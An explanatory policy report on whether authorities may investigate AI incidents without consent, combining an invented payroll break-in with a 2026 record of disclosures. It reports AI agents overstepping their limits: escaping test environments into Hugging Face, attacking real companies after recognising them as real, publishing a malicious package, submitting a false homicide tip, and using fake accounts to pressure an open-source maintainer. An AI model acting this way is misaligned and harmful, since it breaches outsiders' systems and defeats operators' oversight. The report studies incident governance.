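# Investigating safety incidents at AI developers without the consent of those involved

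## What compulsory investigation means and whose consent is at issue

A compulsory investigation is one that a public authority can open and complete without the consent of the people it concerns. For example, after an air accident in the European Union, either the state where it happened or the state that registered the aircraft must investigate, according to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. The state does not need the airline's consent. Companies that build artificial intelligence have begun to have accidents too, but it is much less settled whether anyone outside those companies may investigate without their consent.

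Many of these accidents involve AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves by running programs, opening web pages and sending messages. A developer, the company that trains or tests an agent, often tries it out in a closed test environment where its mistakes should harm nobody, but sometimes the environment is not fully closed. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents acting without authorisation during training or testing, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive of a security company.

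An invented case illustrates the terms. A developer wants to test how well its new agent can break into computers, so it rents a ready-made test environment from an evaluation contractor. The environment contains a simulated payroll server and should have no connection to the internet, but one default setting leaves a route open. The agent fails to break into the simulated server, finds the route, looks up a real payroll company that runs the same software, and breaks into that company's server instead, where it copies some salary records. Nine days later the developer notices and telephones the payroll company. In the settlement, the developer pays for the clean-up plus a further sum, and both companies sign a confidentiality clause. The developer's engineers change the setting, but only in their own copy of the environment. A third company, which has never heard of either of them, rents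 the same environment with the same default and starts testing the following month.

The payroll company is the affected party, meaning an organisation or person outside the developer whose systems, data or interests the incident touched. It received compensation, and the developer kept the incident quiet. The confidentiality clause prevents the third company from learning the one fact it needed, that the default setting is faulty.

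### What counts as an incident

US government agencies have had a term for such a break-in since 16 October 2026, when three of them issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The three were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA, the agency for civilian cyber defence. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses the term "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. It defines this as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator put in place to set the limits of the task or maintain human oversight.

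"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an agent obeys hidden commands planted in a web page (a prompt injection) or acts on a backdoor built into the model, the agencies class its actions as instructed and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. A control near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. The invented case would have been a near-miss if a monitor had stopped the agent just as it found the open route.

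The agencies distinguish cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source. The payroll break-in is both. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment, or moves a machine it should have left alone, may cause a control incident without breaking into anything. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) cites a likely real example, an Anthropic model that filed visa applications on a live State Department website when it was supposed to fill in a practice form.

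A control incident also does not need a victim. The uninstructed actions "may or may not affect an external party", so an agent that disabled its developer's monitoring and did nothing else could qualify. There would be no affected party to complain or settle with, so an authority that relied on complaints would not hear of it.

The vocabulary for AI incidents is still forming. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, included "victim or target" and deceiver, for an attacker or a defender, among the roles that AI can play in an incident. Neither role describes an AI agent that oversteps its limits without being told to. NIST is now considering splitting its general guidance on incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, with one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve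 AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

The October definition would be awkward to use as a trigger for an outside inquiry. "Significant" has no threshold yet, because the agencies leave severity scores to future work. Also, nobody may know on the first day whether an agent acted uninstructed or followed a planted command, since an investigation would have to establish the cause.

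Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the definitions in several laws and find that regulators mostly define narrow categories of harm and leave the general word "incident" undefined. The table lists two of those categories alongside the American terms.

| Term | What has to happen | Can an event without harm count? |
|---|---|---|
| Control incident (NIST, NSA and CISA) | An agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight | Yes; near-misses have a definition of their own |
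| Cybersecurity incident (US federal law) | An occurrence jeopardises information or an information system without lawful authority, or violates law or security policy | Yes; an imminent threat is enough |
| Serious incident (EU AI Act) | An AI system's malfunction leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | Near misses do not |
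| Critical safety incident (California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition) | Tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, causes death or injury; a catastrophic risk causes harm; or a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increases catastrophic risk | Only in the case of deception |

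On that wording, the payroll break-in seems to fall outside the Californian definition, because nobody died or was injured and the agent did not deceive its developer. In the EU, the answer might depend on whether copying the salary records infringed an obligation that protects fundamental rights. An event can therefore clearly meet a standards agency's definition of an incident and still fall outside a statutory one.

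### Reporting and investigation

Reporting an incident means telling an authority what happened, while investigating it means finding out why. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. The slides distinguish this from information sharing, which is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. The reporting party can be the developer, the affected party, an employee or an outside evaluator.

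Many proposals for AI stop at mandatory reporting, a legal duty to tell an authority about an incident. Such a duty does not by itself mean that anyone investigates. In the invented case, the developer could accurately report that an agent had reached an outside server, that engineers had closed the access and that they had informed the owner, yet the third company would be no safer. An investigator would go on to ask where the open route came from and who else rents that environment.

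The EU AI Act requires the provider of an AI system to investigate its own incidents. However, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act contains no specific requirement to report the results.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list four things the recipient of a report may do next: share the information, disclose it, audit the company or take regulatory action. They do not list an inquiry into causes by name, although an audit could come close to one. They also judge that incident investigation and analysis "remain immature in AI". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University separates reporting from investigation, with a framework for collecting reports and an investigative safety board for finding the root causes of significant incidents.

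### Safety investigations and enforcement investigations

A safety investigation looks for the causes of an incident to prevent a repeat, and assigns no blame. An enforcement investigation establishes whether somebody broke a law, and supports a penalty if so. After the payroll break-in, a safety investigator would ask why the environment shipped with an open route, while an enforcement investigator would ask whether the developer had a duty to check for one and neglected it.

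A safety investigation can be compulsory even if it blames nobody. "Compulsory" describes the authority's power, while "safety" and "enforcement" describe what the authority uses it for. Air accident investigators, for example, don't need anyone's permission to investigate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) makes preventing future accidents the sole objective of air safety investigations, "without apportioning blame or liability". In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, and FindLaw's *Nature of investigation* reproduces the federal rule that its investigations are "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties".

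Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, rail and healthcare, and concluded that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare because the two goals often require opposite designs. A company that might volunteer its mistakes to help others will hesitate if the recipient can fine it. Wei and Heim suggest building a separate system for each goal. *Beyond Training* (2026) makes a similar argument about institutions. It points to aviation, where airlines operate, regulators regulate and accident boards investigate, and says that when one body has several of these roles, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. Applying this to AI is an inference from aviation, and it is untested because AI does not yet have separate institutions.

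Two legal devices reduce the conflict where the purposes overlap. A safe harbour shields a party from some penalties if it reports promptly and fully, so the developer in the invented case might get a lower fine by reporting the break-in on the day it found it. A use restriction prevents a court or regulator from using material against the party that gave it to a safety investigation, so the payroll company's lawyers could not quote in court what the developer's engineers told the investigators.

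### Who may prefer silence

The developer has the clearest motive to withhold consent. A candid report records what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Hoefer observes that it could be as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Lawyers already plan for this risk, and a National Law Review commentary on the October practices recommends that companies, where appropriate, run incident investigations under counsel's direction to preserve legal privilege.

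An affected party may want to keep an incident quiet even if it did nothing wrong. If the incident became public, the payroll company's customers would learn that an outsider's software had accessed a server holding their salary data, and some of them would leave. TechRadar notes that several companies whose systems agents reached in 2026 remain unnamed, which is consistent with this motive but doesn't prove it.

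An employee who saw the logs risks losing their job by speaking. An outside evaluator may have helped cause the fault. The same TechRadar article attributes the live internet connection in some of Anthropic's incidents to a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. In the invented case, the contractor supplied the faulty environment and wants to rent it out again.

So four parties can all have reasons to stay silent, and the third company, the one party with a clear interest in the facts, does not know there is anything to ask about.

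### Opening, evidence and publication

Consent can matter when an authority opens an inquiry, collects evidence or publishes the result. In the American rules for transport accidents, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigation Procedures* (2022) has separate sections on the NTSB's responsibility to investigate, its authority during investigations, requests to withhold information, and the release of what investigators learn.

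An authority that needs an invitation can investigate only the incidents that somebody wants it to see. The NTSB needs no invitation and, according to CustomsMobile's *Responsibility of the NTSB*, must investigate several classes of accident, as well as any transport accident that it judges to be catastrophic or to involve recurring problems. When an investigation is optional, a company can try to talk the authority out of it, but an authority with a duty to investigate can't agree not to.

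An authority that can open a case may still depend on the developer for most of the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what investigators are likely to need: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The developer would hold most of this, while the payroll company holds its own server logs. An authority can seek such material through an information request, which is a formal demand for documents or answers. The legal basis of the request determines whether the recipient has to comply.

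The NTSB also has an arrangement between consent and compulsion. Organisations can choose to join an investigation as "parties" to give technical help, but the form their representatives sign forbids them to withhold any relevant information.

The authority may publish everything, nothing, or only the technical findings without names. Consent can matter a good deal in this decision, even if it didn't matter earlier in the investigation. Wei and Heim distinguish open, confidential and anonymous reporting systems by who learns the reporter's identity, and an authority can make a similar choice about the affected party.

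An authority can therefore override a party's wishes when it gathers evidence and still respect them when it publishes its report. Suppose an employee of the evaluation contractor tips off an authority about the payroll break-in. The authority opens a case over the objections of both companies and obtains the agent's logs from the developer and the server logs from the payroll company. Its report identifies the test environment and the faulty default, refers to "a company that processes payroll" and does not mention the employee. The third company reads the report and closes the route. The payroll company keeps most of the protection the confidentiality clause gave it, though it had no say in whether the inquiry took place.

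Conversely, an authority could wait for an invitation and then publish every name. It could also compel all the evidence and publish none of it, and the third company would then keep testing with the route open.

Leaving a company's name out of a report also doesn't always keep its identity secret. If only one payroll company in the country runs the software that the report describes, its customers will work out which company it was. The authority then has to either describe the fault more vaguely or promise secrecy that it cannot provide.

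## What companies disclosed about incidents in 2026, and when

In 2026, AI developers usually decided whether and when anyone outside the company learned of an incident. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that no US federal law clearly requires a company to disclose that its agents broke out of a test. The EU does have a reporting duty, but Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether that duty covered even the year's best-known case. The 2026 record therefore shows fairly well how companies disclose incidents when the choice is largely theirs, although most of the dates come from the companies themselves.

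### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI ran it in a sealed environment with some safeguards switched off. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the program that supplied them with software packages, and searched Hugging Face for solutions to the test. They took credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

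Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. It told law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity in its research network. Staff saw no connection to Hugging Face until 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and made its public announcement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

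OpenAI told Hugging Face about the attack one day after the alert of 19 July and ten days after the attack began, which is the figure in the Tom's Hardware headline *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. But OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble. Around 26 May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another in Artifactory and reaching the internet when they should not have. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, on 6 July told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw behind the takeover, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents were on the public internet again through a different flaw in Artifactory. OpenAI now accepts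 that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

When a company detects an incident depends on what it counts as one. Agents that seize control of the program meant to contain them have plausibly caused a control incident in NIST's sense, but OpenAI treated the July takeover as a security fault to repair. JFrog learned of the flaw behind the takeover, but OpenAI's technical report mentions no warning to Hugging Face before the break-in.

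On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details, and that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July. OpenAI's update the next day was much shorter, with seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026). One important new point was that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI published its full report five weeks after its first announcement, alongside an outside inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

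### One faulty test environment, several developers

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July it stopped all its cyber tests and began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic sent notices to the three organisations on 27 July, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins, and it was still trying to contact the third.

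All three incidents occurred in capture-the-flag tests from Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers. In these tests, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on a simulated network to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the machines a live connection. Neither company knew of the misconfiguration until the July review. Anthropic concedes that carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the logs live, would have helped to expose it sooner.

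In one exercise, the invented target shared its name with a real company's web domain. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead, extracting credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In each run, the model eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning but continued the attack.

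In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner. The model collected its credentials and used them to go further into the company's infrastructure. Anthropic's post mentions notices to PyPI and the three breached organisations, but none to the operators of the other 14 systems. In the remaining exercise, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped after identifying the target as real in its reasoning.

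The same fault affected other developers. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that on 18 September Irregular confirmed that the breaches disclosed by those four companies were all part of one issue, and that it had told the developers in late July. (The Hugging Face break-in had a different cause, since those agents forced their way out of OpenAI's own environment.) The warning seems to have reached the other developers within about a week of Anthropic's discovery. In the invented payroll case, a third company kept using the faulty environment because nobody told it about the fault. Here Irregular, the supplier, warned the other developers, and Anthropic's post also made the fault public.

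Google did not publish anything at that point. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. In one case, Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company with a real company's name, and it guessed a password to the real company's service. In the other two, it used credentials it found in public online repositories. Google confirmed this in September, after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*. It said it had notified the authorities and made sure the three companies knew, but it did not give dates for either.

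Google said it did not announce the breaches because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The company said Gemini had stopped by itself each time. This explanation covers what the model did once inside but not how it got in, which in one case was by guessing a stranger's password. Google's silence probably did little to prolong the fault, because Irregular had already warned the developers. But it kept other people from learning how many developers the fault had affected, and that a second company's models had attacked a real business because of a shared name.

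Meta disclosed the least detail. It said its case involved neither an escape from a secure test environment nor an advanced cyberattack. That is consistent with the Irregular fault, since an agent does not need to escape an environment with an open connection, but Meta's description omits what the agent reached and when. Meta had disclosed the case by early September, when The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* mentioned it as recent. Anthropic reported a fourth hacking incident in September, after one of its researchers had resigned over safety concerns.

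### The Medicare portal

The case with the longest known delay between discovery and notice involved the Australian government. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), OpenAI was testing an internal model, without the usual safeguards, on a question about medical spending. The model tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the server of a statistics website and read non-public files there. The website belonged to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened patient records.

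OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, but the breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *OpenAI a folosit AI ca să scrie emailul*, a Romanian report that relays Guardian Australia. OpenAI did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 84 days after the agent's first access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

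The email went to an inbox for public reports of security flaws. It described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep, confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and rated the incident "low" in impact. The agency then told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the website offline. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. Australian officials also lost some time, and the minister for the public service admitted that her side could have managed the inbox better, although a company that wants a government to act quickly does not normally write to an inbox for public reports.

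OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the weeks before the email "validating and investigating the facts", as reported in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry and withdrew that defence. He said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email.

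Hugging Face had already published partial information in July. Its first notice reported access to a limited set of internal data while the company was still working out the effect on customers. Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company added a detailed timeline on 27 July and publicly corrected a mistaken attribution to a third party on 30 July. Waiting for a complete account would have kept its users uninformed for at least another eleven days.

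On 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, its term for model actions that nobody intended. It published six reports with the framework, none of them about the Medicare case. Incidents that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", on which OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. This gives OpenAI time to warn the affected party and let it fix the vulnerability before attackers read about it, but the public may hear last about the incidents that harmed someone.

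In late September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties about incidents involving its models, and it published anonymised summaries of what the models had done. By the October hearing it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide. In *What Also Happened*, the blogger thezvi complains that OpenAI released this news on Friday afternoons and buried another escape, which happened on 20 September, in one of the announcements.

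Outsiders can occasionally find traces of incidents that no company has disclosed. The research lab Transluce discovered that AI agents had tried, apparently without success, to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. It told the Canadian government on 28 September. Transluce could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, although they resembled other activity by the company's agents, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

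### False forms and false identities

One of Anthropic's two incidents involving web forms happened on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, the model submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. A spam filter caught the tip, so no detective spent time on it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police and Anthropic both made the incident public on 9 October.

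Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* reports that they were incomplete and that the department never processed them. Anthropic has not given a comparable set of dates for these applications. According to Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*, the company said it had informed the White House and every agency involved. Its instructions had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or make purchases, but had not expressly prohibited submitting forms. Anthropic's reason for publishing was almost the opposite of Google's. It said that the impact had been small, but that the same behaviour could do much more damage as models become more powerful.

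In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, gave agents a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions in the real world across 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainer, created fake accounts to simulate independent support, and pressed the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

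AISI published its report on 4 August. According to Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)*, AISI had told GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing, and GitHub suspended the agent's account and helped notify affected users. Anthropic published its own review of the incident on 23 October. It found that the model, Mythos 5, was "very difficult to shift" from the attack, even after staff told the model that it was dealing with real developers.

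### The dates compared

| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to the affected party | Notice to an authority | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July; link to Hugging Face found 20 July | 20 July (Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion) | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July; OpenAI told the EU AI Office, no date given | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
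| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 15 September, by Services Australia | Late September, by the prime minister |
| Gemini in three companies | May | Warning from Irregular in late July | Yes, no date given | Yes, no date given | 18 September |
| Claude in three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July; one organisation still out of reach on 30 July | None mentioned | 30 July |
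| Claude's false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | White House, no date given | 9 October |
| Claude's visa applications | No date given | No date given | Yes, no date given | White House, no date given | October |
| Meta's case | No date given | Warning from Irregular in late July | No date given | None mentioned | By early September |
| AISI's test | July | No date given | GitHub, before 4 August | AISI is a government body | 4 August by AISI; 23 October by Anthropic |

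In most cases with full dates, more time passed before detection than between detection and notice. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the Medicare break-in and then at least 29 to report it. Anthropic took 72 days to find the police tip and nine to report it. It found its earliest break-in about three months after it happened and sent the notice within four days. A legal deadline that runs from the day of discovery would have shortened OpenAI's 29-day reporting delay, but not the time it took to find the break-in.

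Hugging Face's decision to publish led to several of the discoveries. OpenAI matched the credentials it found to a break-in that was already public, and announced its role. The announcement prompted Anthropic's review, which exposed the Irregular fault and resulted in the warning to the other developers. OpenAI found the Australian breaches in a review that also followed the Hugging Face case. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had settled the matter privately, some of these reviews might have started later or not at all.

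### What the affected parties asked for

Hugging Face published first, reported the incident to law enforcement, and then worked with OpenAI on the investigation. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret", and OpenAI included the remark in its announcement. He also said that he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI. The Record could not establish whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Hugging Face does not appear to have sued OpenAI or demanded that it publish its records. The public pressure for more detail came from executives elsewhere in the industry.

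The Philadelphia police publicly called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and told Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards. The Australian prime minister objected to both the delay and the choice of a public inbox.

The one documented wish to control publication came from inside the Australian government. On 18 September a ministerial adviser noticed press coverage of OpenAI's new framework and asked whether the company was about to make the Medicare breach public. Garrett McDonald, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia, replied by text message that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". His team was still checking its logs, and the prime minister announced the breach within days, so the message is better evidence of a wish to control the timing than of a wish to hide the incident. It shows that an affected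 party, whether a public agency or a private company, may try to stop a developer from disclosing an incident while that party is still working out what happened.

The companies that Claude and Gemini broke into remain unnamed, and there is no evidence so far that any of them asked for anonymity. Anthropic said it withheld most of its transcripts "to protect the organizations affected", but that doesn't mean they asked it to. OpenAI's technical report names JFrog and the cloud company Modal but calls another service, on which agents stored stolen credentials, only "Organization 1". It gives no reason for the difference. Thezvi writes that OpenAI lets the targets decide whether to disclose. If so, some of the more than 100 organisations it notified may have chosen not to, but their choices are not public.

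Trajectory Labs and the research institute Epoch AI published accounts voluntarily, as AISI did, so organisations sometimes choose to disclose incidents that embarrass them.

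## Reasons to override a wish for silence, and reasons to respect it

When a developer and an affected party both choose silence, they have usually reached a settlement that suits them both. The state normally leaves such settlements alone, so an authority needs a reason to investigate anyway.

### What a private settlement leaves out

One reason to override a wish for silence is economic. An investigation produces knowledge about a fault that every other developer with the same fault can use. Because those developers take no part in the settlement, the two parties don't count this benefit, and will sometimes choose silence when an investigation would do more good than harm overall. An authority that needs their consent cannot correct this.

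Suppose an inquiry in the payroll case would cost $1 million to run and would cost the developer and the payroll company another $2 million between them in lost customers and legal costs. Twenty other developers rent the same test environment, and each has a one-in-ten chance of a similar break-in that would cost some stranger $3 million. The expected loss to strangers is 20 × 0.1 × $3 million, or $6 million, so an inquiry that prevented those break-ins would be worth its total cost of $3 million. With ten other developers, it would break even. If the fault existed only in the developer's own code, the inquiry would still cost $3 million but would protect only that developer's future victims.

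Companies do share such lessons voluntarily. Irregular, for example, told other developers about its faulty test environment soon after Anthropic found the problem. But Irregular supplied all of them, so it knew whom to tell. Developers without a common supplier could in theory buy the information, but they don't know it exists. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research institute GovAI, finds that the limited, voluntary investigations of 2026 identified concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered. The brief adds that the EU's reporting rules don't require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry.

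Careless developers' silence may also harm careful ones. Sean McGregor launched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), he argues that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one caused.

The economic argument is sound for faults that several developers share, but such faults don't always require an investigation. In the payroll case the developer already knows which setting is wrong, and a legal duty to warn other users would protect them more cheaply. An investigation is worth its extra cost when the parties don't know the cause, have misunderstood it or can't be trusted to describe it.

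### The developer as its own investigator

A developer that investigates itself decides which questions to ask, which logs to read and what to publish. Some findings could seriously harm it, such as evidence that managers ignored a warning. People tend to look less hard for answers that would hurt them, so someone the findings wouldn't hurt should be able to investigate.

The bias can affect which questions investigators ask, even if they answer every one honestly. A developer could explain in detail why its agents attacked another company during a test without asking whether it should have run the test. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that inquiries into the Hugging Face break-in may help OpenAI defend itself if they focus on the model's behaviour and neglect the design of its environment and management's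 decisions. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, lists some of those decisions: OpenAI chose to develop a system with these capabilities, chose the test's conditions and objectives, and chose to leave safeguards off.

Still, OpenAI's own report included the warnings it had missed in May and June, which a company intent on protecting itself might have left out. Anthropic searched its own records and found break-ins that two of the victims had not noticed. Chris Parker, a business professor, compares the situation to product recalls, where companies sometimes discover defects that customers and regulators cannot observe (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). An authority that kept the developer out of the investigation would lose the help of the people who understand the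 system best.

The developer could also invite outside investigators, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood Research. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls the limits of that investigation "terrifying". Invited investigators depend on the developer for access, and the developer can set the scope. In July a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the White House for a broader investigation, according to MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident*. The government would work with independent auditors and assess how the breach occurred and whether OpenAI's safeguards and the existing reporting mechanisms were adequate.

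Public investigators have interests too. A prosecutor may want a conviction, and a senator may want a hearing that makes the news. So the argument supports an investigator who neither answers to the developer nor gains from finding it guilty. The developer's engineers would still do much of the technical work, but the investigator would choose the questions and check the answers against the records.

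### Silence under pressure

A company's wish for silence deserves respect if the company formed it freely. However, an affected party may depend on the developer commercially. Suppose the payroll company uses the developer's model to answer its customers' questions, and the contract is up for renewal next month. It may agree to silence for fear of a higher price. Or its head of security may want silence because the break-in would embarrass him, even though an inquiry would benefit the company as a whole. In either case, an authority has less reason to treat the company's refusal as decisive.

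But this argument applies to much of business life. Companies often settle with larger companies they depend on, and courts don't cancel the settlements merely because of that dependence. Officials who override a refusal because they suspect pressure are claiming to know the company's interests better than its managers do. They may also be wrong about the pressure. Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in by OpenAI's agents even though OpenAI was its customer at the time.

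Even where a company that depends on the developer is under real pressure to stay silent, that pressure only weakens a reason for leaving the parties alone. The reason to investigate has to come from something else, such as a shared fault or other victims. A compulsory power could still help the dependent company. If the developer offered a discount in return for silence, the company could answer that the authority would investigate regardless of any agreement between them.

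### Victims who do not know

The payroll company can consent only for itself. Suppose the agent had first passed through a shipping company's server and left a stolen password there. The shipping company hasn't noticed, so it can't change the password, warn its customers or object to the settlement. The developer's logs may be the only record of what happened. Nobody had the right to give up the shipping company's interests, so the settlement doesn't justify leaving those logs unread.

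OpenAI's first announcement about Hugging Face left out some victims. A week later, the company mentioned four compromised accounts on other services. Branch cites a Reuters report that a Modal customer was among the victims.

A developer can search for other victims and notify them without an authority's help, as OpenAI eventually did with more than 100 organisations. A legal duty to notify could make less willing developers notify victims too. But the duty would cover only the victims they find, and they would decide how thoroughly to search.

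An authority could check the search by reading the relevant logs, without seeing the whole history of the research project, so this argument supports only a narrow power. Within those limits, it is the hardest to answer of the arguments for overriding a wish for silence, because nobody consulted the people it protects.

### What the affected party stands to lose

The payroll company did nothing wrong, yet exposure could drive away its customers, prompt lawsuits and show attackers where to try next. If an authority imposes those risks so that other companies can learn, it uses the victim of one accident to protect others from future accidents. On this view, the company's refusal should be final.

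The argument is partly about harm and partly about autonomy, the victim's right to decide how to respond to a wrong done to it. A victim can usually sue, settle, forgive or get back to work. That right clearly covers the payroll company's own claim for compensation. It less clearly covers withholding the facts of the incident, because the salary records describe other people and the faulty environment threatens other companies. Courts compel innocent witnesses to testify when others need what they know, and most people accept this as a burden of living under law.

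Most of the harm in overriding a wish for silence comes from publication, and an authority can often reduce it by leaving the company's name out of the report.

The harm from exposure is also uncertain. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, tells Bloomberg Government that incident reporting could lead to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, replies that reporting would reduce that risk, because a company that learned from reported incidents could show a court that it had acted reasonably. Her argument applies better to a developer than to a payroll company that has never tested an AI agent. The affected party therefore still has a strong claim to stay unnamed, but a weaker claim to withhold the evidence.

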